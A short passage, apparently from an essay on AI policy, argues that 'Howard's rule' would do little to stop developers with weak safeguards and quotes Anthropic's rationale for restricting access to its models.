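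Howard's rule does least to prevent models with weak safeguards. When Anthropic introduced its limits, it wrote that enforcing them "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms" (quoted in Interconnects). Howard's rule would let those actors use the best available model, and the one developer that had to do without it might be the most careful.
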